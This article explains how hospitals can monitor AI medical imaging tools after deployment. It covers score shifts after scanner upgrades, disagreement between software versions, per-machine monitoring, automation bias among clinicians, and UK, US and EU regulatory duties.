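An update to X-ray equipment can make an unchanged AI system produce different results. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where the AI's recall rate tripled, to nearly half of all examinations, after a routine software upgrade to the mammography system. Setting a new threshold for the upgraded images brought the rate back to normal. A new threshold can work when an update shifts all the scores by a similar amount, but it would not help if an artefact had made healthy patients score higher than sick ones.

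Changes to the AI itself can matter just as much. In another of the College's cases, a hospital ran an old and a new version of a lung-nodule tool on the same CT scans. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to alter follow-up. A fixed set of stored scans works well for comparing software versions, but to test a new detector or new image processing, the hospital needs new images from the changed machine, because the stored ones were made without those changes.

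Monitoring each machine separately reveals a fault much sooner. Suppose the artefact in the earlier example comes from a single machine that takes 5% of the hospital's films. Among 400 pneumonia-free patients across the hospital, the expected number of false alarms rises from 40 to 50, which could easily be chance. On that machine's 20 films, it rises from two to 12. The hospital can notice this without confirmed diagnoses, because the share of that machine's films that the AI flags will also jump.

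The Royal College of Radiologists also recommends tracking how often the AI and clinicians disagree. In its example for pneumothorax, a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% between two audits prompts a review. But if clinicians accept the AI's false alarms, disagreement will stay low while accuracy falls. The College's example audit partly avoids this by starting in shadow mode, in which the AI runs but clinicians don't see its output. A hospital could briefly repeat shadow mode after each major change.

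The audit then compares detection by radiologists, and by emergency doctors who have not yet received the radiology report, before and after clinicians start to see the output. The College says hospitals can adapt the protocol to other conditions. For pneumonia, a before-and-after comparison would need to account for winter peaks and other changes over time. The College's measures for clinicians focus on cases found or missed, so a hospital worried about artefacts should also count patients whom clinicians wrongly diagnosed or treated.

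In its pilot with the company Newton's Tree, the MHRA tried monitoring clinicians' behaviour as it happened. A review of 180 reports at two hospital sites found a pattern of over-reliance on the AI at one of them. Contributing factors included fatigue, time pressure, distraction and experience. Two sites are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but the pilot suggests that hospitals can look for automation bias during ordinary work, before a patient is harmed.

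### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

The Royal College of Radiologists' March 2026 guidance tells UK departments to monitor AI on different scanners and image-processing software, and to be especially vigilant after any change to either. It also suggests asking suppliers whether they revalidate performance when a hospital introduces a new scanner or processing update. The guidance doesn't name artefacts as a separate category to test, and its comparison of clinicians before and after AI is an example audit, not a controlled experiment.

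The guidance is professional advice, but one part reflects a legal duty. Since 1 October 2024, UK providers have had to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, including its current version and the year they installed it. When false alarms suddenly rise, providers can use that record to check whether the AI software changed at about the same time. Manufacturers have separate duties to monitor their products after sale.

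The MHRA ran its pilot from May 2024 to March 2025, and four of the five chosen manufacturers completed it. The MHRA concluded that existing reporting schemes are underused and that problems such as automation bias are often discovered only after harm occurs, if at all. One recommendation is that the regulator consider guidance on who should monitor how clinicians interact with AI. The summary of the pilot's findings includes no requirement to test products on scanner artefacts or in reader studies.

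US rules go further for software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. Under 21 CFR 892.2070, the manufacturer must show that the software improves readers' performance. The test images must also include enough cases from important subgroups, including those defined by how the images were acquired, to estimate performance in each. But the regulation does not mention artefacts or require manufacturers to test clinicians using the software under each acquisition condition. Under 21 CFR 892.2080, manufacturers of triage software, which moves urgent films up the queue, must show that the triage is effective but need not show that clinicians read the films more accurately.

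The EU's AI Act sets broader duties for high-risk systems, a category that can include diagnostic software. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the environment where they operate. Article 14 requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to stay aware of automation bias. Neither article prescribes a reader study or a test with artefacts. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.
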